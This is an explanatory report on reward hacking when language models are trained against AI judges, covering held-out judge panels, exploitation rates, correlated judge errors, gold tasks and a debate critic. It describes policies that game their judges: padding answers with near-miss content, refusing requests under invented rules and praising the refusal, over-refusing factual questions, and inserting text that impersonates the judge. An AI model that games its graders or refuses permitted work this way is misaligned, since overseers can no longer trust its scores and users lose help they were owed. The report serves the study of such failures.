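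Developers also have to avoid using the held-out judge for smaller decisions, such as which checkpoint to release. Choosing the one it scores highest also selects for its mistakes, because a top score is partly luck. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), one model supplied the reward, measured progress and determined which of ten checkpoints looked best. The average score it gave on 81 questions rose from 0.756 to 0.795. An independent judge's average rose less, from 0.772 to 0.795, but that judge graded newly sampled answers, so chance may account for some of the difference.

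### From a gold reward model to AI judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an early version of this comparison at OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized a policy against a small model and scored the results with the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

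They described the gold score in reinforcement learning with a simple formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The gold score, starting from zero, then follows

R(d) = d (α − β log d).

The coefficient α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β reflects how quickly those gains turn into losses. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer before the gold score fell.

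In this set-up, the gold model was right by construction, because its labels defined the task. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want. For instance, raters may choose an answer that only appears to meet their needs. A held-out judge in ordinary use makes errors of this kind and others.

Developers also can't skip the comparison with a stronger judge by testing the training judge beforehand. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories the way a larger gold judge did. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before answering matched the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.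 In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating, computed from pairwise wins as in chess, climbed to 803 and fell to 501 by the end.

The choice of gold judge may have influenced that ranking, because the gold judge also answered directly. A different model compared 80 pairs of outputs from the two kinds of run and preferred the direct-answer version in 42, about half. The drop within a single run is easier to trust than the ranking between runs, because the drop does not depend on the gold judge favouring one kind of training judge.

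In their survey, Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a trusted score alongside the training reward and measure the judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

### A weak and a strong judge in medicine and science

The medical runs described earlier come from a larger study by Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, built around a panel of judges held out of training. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions in some runs and 19,806 science questions in others. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI that costs substantially more to run. All other settings were the same. The reward was the total weight of the rubric criteria that the training judge marked as met, divided by the weight of all the criteria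 in that question's rubric.

The panel consisted of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were among the strongest models of their time. They received the same answers, rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's had to come from the judges.

Before training, the researchers compared both candidates with the panel's majority verdict on the original policy's answers. The strong judge agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it erred mostly by being generous. It wrongly gave credit for 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria. (Its false-positive rates were higher than this, because they count only the criteria that an answer failed to meet.)

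### The exploitation rate

A falling or stalled panel score shows that something is wrong, but it mixes what training has taught the policy with what the policy could do from the start. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training judge marks as met at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

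exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) ÷ (weight of all new credits).

Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question has six criteria, and the policy's answer changes between steps 100 and 125.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
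| Names the risk to the kidneys and explains it | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Warns against taking two similar painkillers together | 3 | Not met | Not met | 0 of 3 |

The first four criteria are newly credited, with a total weight of 5 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 14. The whole panel rejects the credits for the kidney explanation and the warning signs, which together weigh 7, so the exploitation rate is 7/14, or 50%. The credit for the safer painkiller does not count as exploitation because one panel member accepts it. If two rejections out of three were enough, the rate would be 9/14, or 64%.

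In the actual runs, Mahmoud and colleagues pooled these weights over 300 test questions per field.

| Field | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 75.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
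| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise without a concealed failure. If the policy runs out of real improvements, errors will make up more of its new credits even when the judge misses the same share of errors as before. But the training reward would then level off too. Under the weak judge it kept rising, and in every run it was highest at or just before the last checkpoint. Meanwhile, the panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. If reward keeps rising while quality stalls, the judge is accepting either more of the unmet criteria or more of the met ones. The panel unanimously rejected most of the new credits, which points to the unmet ones.

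The rate also says little about how much of the total reward is undeserved. The policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so a criterion can lose its credit by chance and regain it later. The rate counts the regained credit as new but ignores the loss. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used a cumulative measure instead. They put both scores on a common scale and calculated

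capture index = 1 − (gain in held-out score ÷ gain in training reward).

If the training reward has risen by 1.0 standard deviation and the held-out score by 0.4, the index is 0.6, so 60% of the gain does not appear in the held-out score. In their experiments with small open models, the index ended between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the policy and training judge. In one run, it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The held-out score levelled off but did not collapse, which they attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

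### A separate health test

Mahmoud and colleagues also ran the medical checkpoints on 1,000 HealthBench conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and had another model, GPT-4.1, grade the answers. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The researchers report that it lost a quarter of its gain, but the scores they list give about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score afterward.

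The decline began close to the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer watching either measure would have known to stop at about the same time. The training reward gave no such warning. (A signal computed from the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap, peaked at a similar time, and a later section covers it.)

### How the judges went wrong

GPT-5.4 examined the explanations behind 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs and described why the training judge had erred. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three main kinds of error, which occurred about equally often.

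In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only some of them. For the criterion in the example above, an answer that names the risk to the kidneys without explaining it would earn full credit. The grading instructions required an answer to meet every part of a criterion, except items listed only as examples.

In 34.6% of cases, the judge credited something the answer had only implied. For example, if an answer tells people with high blood pressure to be careful with ibuprofen, the judge may infer that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and credit the answer for saying so. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, where the answer covered the right topic but did not make the required claim. A passage about stomach pain might earn credit for a criterion about kidney damage because both are side effects.

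The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy was producing more of the near-misses that the judge had accepted from the beginning, rather than discovering a new trick such as answering with a single symbol. A developer who skims a few answers could easily overlook these near-misses, because each one looks like a reasonable attempt to meet the criterion.

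### The same panel without the rubric

The comparison so far can find only faults that the rubric covers, because the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge. To find faults that the rubric leaves out, developers have to ask the held-out judge a different question.

Mahmoud and colleagues did this with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. As described earlier, the panel mostly preferred the trained policy when grading with the rubric and the original policy when grading without it. Without the rubric, the panel gave the trained policy an average overall rating of 3.89 out of 7, compared with 4.91 for the original. The trained policy's answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

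Asking for an overall rating without the rubric also changes the diagnosis for the weak judge. With the rubric, the panel's score for the medical policy improved and then stalled. Without it, GPT-5.4's overall rating of the same policy fell by 2.26 points, more than twice the 0.95-point fall under the strong judge. A developer who used the panel only with the rubric would have seen that training stopped helping, but not that it had made the answers worse.

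The rubrics mostly rewarded content, which may explain why a higher score would go with a worse answer. A longer answer has more chances to include that content, but each added claim can also be false, usually with little effect on the score. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of criteria about correctness and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining the policy with a better-balanced rubric.

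HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics. On HealthBench questions, the panel preferred the same answer with and without the rubric 58.5% of the time, leaving out ties, compared with only 27.8% on the original medical questions. The questions also differed, so the difference in weighting may explain only part of the higher agreement.

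The question without a rubric was not neutral either. The models were told to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original policy's shorter answers. No doctors compared the two policies. The reversal is strong evidence that the verdict depends on the question, but weaker evidence that patients would be better off with the original policy.

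Training on rubrics does not always end this way. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025) trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, so the researchers set a strict length limit. For each criterion, the judge also checked the relevant part of the plan against general guidelines, including one against overlooked flaws. In a 225-hour study of machine-learning plans, human experts preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of research goals. A held-out jury of leading AI models also scored the trained model higher on medical and other research plans.

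Both measures should help if missing penalties and growing length caused the trouble in the medical runs. But the tasks also differed, so the contrast does not show which difference mattered. Gupta and Joshi argue more generally that errors in the judge and errors in the rubric need to be measured separately.

### Failures that an average score can hide

A held-out judge can catch only failures that occur on the questions it grades. Wang, Du and colleagues had scored their policies on general instructions, which rarely included unanswerable questions. They then asked the policies about 300 invented studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. An honest answer would have been that the policy could not verify them. Policies trained against one reward model made up details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% to 95% before training.

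Policies trained against another reward model invented less but left many more ordinary factual questions unanswered. One left 67% unanswered, up from 10% before training, and another left 98%, up from 21%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The average held-out score levelled off and did not reveal these habits. Developers therefore need questions that test for the failures they are worried about, as well as a sample of everyday questions.

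Some failures also become visible only across many answers. In one run with a high gold rating, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. A judge that is given two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, and each opening may be good on its own. They found the problem by counting repeated lines, which requires no judge.

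### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts on individual criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that weights matching the experts' passes and fails equally. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, roughly as high as the agreement between human experts in earlier studies. The weak training judge scored 76.3 and 74.5.

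The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, almost the same as the panel, so by the experts' standard the panel was hardly more accurate than the judge it was checking. The panel rejected 15–28% of new credits under the strong judge, and some of those rejections may have been mistakes. The researchers call their exploitation rates a lower bound because the panel had to be unanimous, but this is true only if its unanimous rejections are correct. The rise in the exploitation rate under the weak judge is more convincing than any single rate, because a constant rate of panel error would not produce it.

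The expert check also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained against these judges. It shows that the panel can apply a rubric to ordinary answers about as well as an expert, but not that the panel remains as accurate on answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps against a related judge. Both training judges came from OpenAI, as did one member of the panel.

Using models from several companies reduces this risk less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

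k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people, so the figure does not carry over directly to medical rubrics, but it shows why a unanimous verdict is not equivalent to a gold label. An answer that exploits a weakness shared by the training judge and the panel earns reward without widening the gap between their scores. Gupta and Joshi report that this happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where the policy's outputs eventually fooled the held-out judge too.

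## When is the held-out judge fooled as well?

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University found policies that had learned to refuse users' requests and then praise the refusal. Both the training judge and the held-out judge gave these answers high scores.

### A policy that fooled both judges

In the experiment, GPT-OSS-120B stood in for human raters and scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models, to reproduce these scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly. Others reasoned first, and most of those had also learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of training the policies, which were built on three open models. GPT-OSS-120B, the source of the judges' training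 scores, was also the held-out judge, and at intervals it scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test instructions.

With the direct judges, the failure was easy to see because most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their held-out scores eventually fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving too far from the original policy prevented it.

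With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges (4 and 8 billion parameters), both scores rose. The held-out score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers found out why only by reading the outputs. The policies had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule against it, and declare the refusal correct. One policy did this consistently in the 100 or so outputs the researchers inspected. They rewrote the held-out judge's instructions several times to target the pattern, but the judge still missed it.

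That policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different instructions, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, nearly as many as OpenAI's far more capable o3, and 39% of the comparisons on a set of harder prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, won 91% and 86%, respectively. Agreement between two or even three judges therefore doesn't prove that a policy's answers are good.

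The training judges' accuracy does not explain when the failure showed. The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with held-out judge | Did the held-out scores show the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B | 89.7 | Yes |
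| 4B, reasoning, no imitation | 85.1 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | No |

The 8B judge without imitation and the 4B judge with it agreed with the held-out judge, GPT-OSS-120B, almost equally often, but only the 4B judge produced policies that fooled GPT-OSS-120B. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the stronger model's reasoning makes a training judge more effective. But imitation may have copied the held-out judge's weaknesses along with its skill, so that whatever fooled the 4B judge also fooled GPT-OSS-120B. If so, a held-out judge could miss failures when the training judge has learned to imitate it.

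Imitation was not enough by itself, because judges that imitated only brief reasoning led to more visible reward hacking. It also cannot explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled, since that model had no part in training the judges. But GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as GPT-OSS-120B, so its verdicts are weak evidence of how a judge from another company would have done.

### How a small overlap grows

A held-out judge can accept the same wrong answers as the training judge even if it isn't a copy of it. Suppose a policy gives 100 wrong medical answers. The training judge accepts 20 of them, and the held-out judge accepts 10, including 8 that the training judge also accepted.

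| | Held-out judge accepts | Held-out judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge accepts | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Training judge rejects | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

At this point the held-out judge misses 10% of the errors. Suppose training then leaves only errors of the kinds that the training judge accepts, in the same mix as before. The held-out judge now misses 8 in 20, or 40%. If the two judges' misses were unrelated, it would miss only 2 in 20, which is still 10%.

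More generally, let t and f be the shares of wrong answers that the training judge and the held-out judge accept before training, and let φ be the correlation between their acceptances. After training has moved all errors into the group that the training judge accepts, the held-out judge's false-positive rate is

f + φ √( f (1 − f) (1 − t) ÷ t ).

In the example φ is 0.5, which gives 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40.

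If half the policy's answers are wrong, this shift raises the held-out judge's approval by 15 percentage points even though no more answers are correct. The training judge's approval rises by 40 points, so a gap still opens between them. But a developer who trusted the held-out judge would mistake more than a third of the training judge's gain for real improvement.

The rate can also go well above 40%. A policy may settle on one kind of error, as the refusing policies did, and if both judges accept that kind, the held-out judge misses nearly all of the policy's errors.

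### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong options that would seem plausible to anyone, but a judge that makes the same mistake will still accept the wrong answer.

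Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but in the first collection accuracy had a larger effect. Sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to this agreement, and raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added more than 5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore takes the agreement observed between two models, subtracts what independent models of the same accuracy would show, and divides by the largest possible excess:

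similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their capability. When nine models judged free-text answers without an answer key, all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version). Keeping the policy's own model off the panel therefore does not remove this bias.

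The pattern is stronger in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three judges count as only 1.4 independent votes by the earlier formula for effective votes.

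Judge pairs with one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small open judges to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone, because the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time.

Voting methods cannot recover much of the missing independence. Kohli tried schemes that weight judges by their accuracy. Even with access to the correct answers, these schemes closed at most 11% of the gap between his panel and an independent one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) had found the same limit with older reward models in *Helping or Herding?*, where they trained policies against several reward models at once. This reduced reward hacking, especially when the reward models differed from the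 start of pretraining and not just in the final stage. Some hacking remained because all the reward models made similar errors.

### Do errors that fool one judge fool others?

Most of these correlations come from ordinary outputs, which nobody had optimized against a judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the overlap after training. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and learned from those verdicts. Instructions that suppressed its reasoning kept it weak, so it made many mistakes. Its approval rate for its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Other models then judged the same answers.

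| Judge | False-positive rate, before → after | Relative fall in rejections of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% → 91% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 76% → 92% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 48% → 57% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% → 55% | 20% |

The last column adjusts for the judges' different starting points. Qwen3-4B, for example, rejected 35% of wrong answers before training and 9% afterwards, a fall of 73%. By this measure, the Llama judge held up well, but the Gemma judge did worse than two larger judges from the policy's own family. The table comes from one run. Over three runs, the share of wrong answers that all three families accepted rose further on average, to 65%.

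Adding the other judges to the reward made the problem worse. When an answer had to satisfy judges from all three families to earn reward, the policy learned to satisfy them all. A fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found less transfer on the same kind of problem. He trained two small Qwen policies against separate judges of different strengths. With the smaller policy, the false-positive rate rose from 45% to 99% for the weakest Qwen judge and from 16% to 47% for the strongest. He then gave a small Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled these judges.

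The Llama judge rejected errors that had fooled the weakest judge only 5% less often than ordinary errors for one policy, and more often than ordinary errors for the other. It rejected errors that had fooled the two stronger judges 7% to 36% less often, although some of the supposed errors in the strongest judge's case were correct answers that the marking program had misread. A held-out judge may therefore give a clearer warning when the training judge is weak. The reason is unclear from Wang's data, since simple arithmetic slips were about as common under all three judges.

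### What makes a held-out judge more independent

The easiest precaution is to choose a held-out judge from a different model family than the training judge, but it is common to use one from the same family. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for instance, used GPT-OSS-20B as a training judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as the held-out judge.

The clearest benefit comes from not letting a model check its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even when they weren't told which model wrote each answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also compared judges across model families. It found that judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the policy's, and that strong reasoning models gained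 most from a judge of another family.

Choosing a held-out judge from a different model family offers less protection when both judges are leading models. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised grading models from two vendors, and all of them tended to make the same errors.

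An outside judge can also confirm a gain. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes an agent that improved through better instructions instead of further training. On 12 tasks, the judges from the original model family measured a gain of 0.069, and Claude Opus 4.8, from another company, measured 0.129. The sample is small, but the gain did not depend on one company's judges.

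Neither the policy nor the training judge should have been trained on the held-out judge's outputs, either. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured models trained on text written by the judge or a related model. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge had written the text, 19.3% when a model derived from the judge had, 8.9% for another model of the same series, and 2.8% for one from a different series of the same family. These figures concern the policy's training data. For the training judge, the best evidence is the contrast between imitating and non-imitating judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Since companies rarely publish everything they train on, developers may be unable to fully check whether either model was trained on the held-out judge's outputs.

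Giving a judge extra information can help more than switching to a judge from another model family. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied judges that shared mistaken rejections rather than mistaken acceptances. They trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with that judge then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the loss.

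Judges from four different developers shared this doubt. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five judges led to nearly the same refusals. The policies kept all the capitals when the judge could see the reference answer, and also when the judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is much stronger and did not see the references. These judges supplied the reward rather than checking a policy trained by another judge, but the information should help in either role. Where no reference answer exists, a source document can partly replace it, as with the claims that judges checked far better once they saw the sources.

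Asking the held-out judge a different question can also make its errors differ from the training judge's. For example, the panel judging medical answers reversed its preference when it judged them without the rubric. Zhou also varied the question on 128 mathematics problems. The Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject an answer if unsure, but only 1.2% when told to write down its own answer before comparing.

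A judge that works out its own answer accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake. If its answer is independent of the one it is checking, its false-positive rate cannot exceed its error rate on the problems being judged. When allowed to reason, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them.

Having the judge write its own solution first requires a final answer that can be compared and a judge able to find it. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs, then calculated their excess approval by subtracting the share that worked from the share the judge approved. Writing its own solution first reduced an 8B judge's excess approval from 38 to 23 percentage points, but raised a 1.7B judge's from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. Nobody appears to have tested the method on open-ended work such as medical advice, where two good answers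 may have almost no sentences in common.

### When the held-out judge is the weaker one

Developers who want an independent judge may choose an older or smaller one, and a policy can also become more capable than a judge that was once stronger. The held-out judge may then mistake a real gain for a failure. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In their study, a model's answer counted as correct only if it matched the judge's own, so a model got no credit for being right where the judge was wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges assessed other models' answers much better on questions the judges could answer themselves, which suggests that ordinary judging has the same weakness.

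Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, the medical policy used to get 15 hard ones wrong and now gets them right. The held-out judge shares some of the policy's old misconceptions, so it accepted 9 of the 15 wrong answers but accepts only 4 of the 15 correct ones. Its approval falls by 5 percentage points while true quality rises by 15. If the training judge has the knowledge to recognise the improvement, the reward rises. A developer would see the reward rise and the held-out score fall, as they would with a concealed failure, and might discard the better checkpoint. To tell which judge is right, the developer would need reliable answers to the disputed questions, because the two scores alone can't settle it.

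## What can tasks with known answers show?

When two judges disagree, a developer needs a verdict that depends on neither. Gold tasks provide one because the developer already knows their answers. Suppose the company training the medical policy mixes 1,000 gold tasks into its ordinary questions. At each checkpoint, the policy answers them, the training judge grades the answers without seeing the answer key, and the developers compare the grades with the key. The judge has no key for ordinary questions, and it would make different mistakes on the gold tasks if it could look up the answers. The developers also keep the key out of the reward. Otherwise, training would correct mistakes on the gold tasks in particular, and the gold tasks would no longer resemble the ordinary questions.

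The comparison gives the policy's accuracy and the judge's false-positive rate (FPR), which approval alone does not give. In this invented example, accuracy falls by two points in both cases, and only the FPR distinguishes them.

| | Correct answers | Correct and accepted | Wrong answers | Wrong but accepted | Approval | FPR | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 600 | 510 | 400 | 120 | 63.0% | 30% | 0.56 |
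| Step 500, graceful degradation | 580 | 493 | 420 | 126 | 61.9% | 30% | 0.56 |
| Step 500, concealed failure | 580 | 493 | 420 | 252 | 74.5% | 60% | 0.28 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which summarises in one number how well the judge's verdicts agree with the truth. If a judge accepts *a* correct and *b* wrong answers, and rejects *c* correct and *d* wrong ones, then

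MCC = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √( (a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d) ).

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. The MCC is convenient for plotting over time, but it also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. If the judge's error rates stayed where they were at step 100 but the policy answered 95% of the questions correctly, the MCC would drop from 0.56 to 0.31. Developers should therefore look at the two error rates as well.

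Known answers can also show whether errors are becoming harder to spot as accuracy improves. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well a model's explanations help raters judge whether its answers are right. Across seven models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose substantially with model size and further training, but the explanations became no more helpful, and sometimes less so, especially for wrong answers.

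### Competition mathematics with an AI judge

The most complete measurement of this kind is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a policy model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run. They trained on half of the problems and measured on the other half.

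The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the experiment resembles a future in which developers use an older model to supervise a newer one.

Reward rose throughout training. Accuracy on the held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's MCC declined steadily. Kenton and colleagues tracked the MCC instead of the FPR, but their curves imply that the FPR rose. After the peak, the judge approved more answers while fewer were correct. If it had only become better at accepting correct answers, its MCC would have risen. Since the MCC fell, the judge must have been accepting more of the wrong answers, which makes this a concealed failure.

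The policy's methods were crude. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge, wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps, and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The scores did not show this failure, but anyone who read a few solutions would have noticed it.

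The tricks also worked on problems outside the training set. When the answer key supplied the reward, the policy earned much more on training problems than on held-out ones, but this gap was far smaller with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a judge's weakness on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. The gold-task method can therefore reveal what a policy has learned even if the policy never trained on the gold tasks.

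### An opposing critic

The researchers then had the same policy also act as a critic, which argued against each solution in at most 50 to 150 words. The judge read both the solution and the critique before voting. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. Training improved both roles at once, but only the solutions matter, since developers would discard the critic before releasing the model.

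| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls | Declines steadily |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Levels off | Stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levels off | No judge involved |

Training on the judge's verdicts scored 72.6, and training on the true answers scored 77.3. Adding the critic raised the judge-trained score to 74.7, which closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the plateau more useful than the extra two points. Without an answer key, developers cannot tell when performance peaks and so cannot stop training there, which makes a method that stays near its peak much safer than one that declines afterward.

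With the judge alone, errors became harder for the judge to catch. With the critic, quality levelled off and the judge kept most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is close to graceful degradation. No other experiment covered here shows both outcomes so clearly on the same task with the same judge.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. Some of the plateau may therefore come from slower training, and a run with the judge alone at the lower rate would have been a fairer comparison. The stable MCC was also measured with a judge that had just read a critique, and a user who reads only the solution might not catch the remaining errors as often. The evidence comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with the critic and one with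 the answer key. The critic runs used different word limits and prompts, though the researchers found that they behaved similarly.

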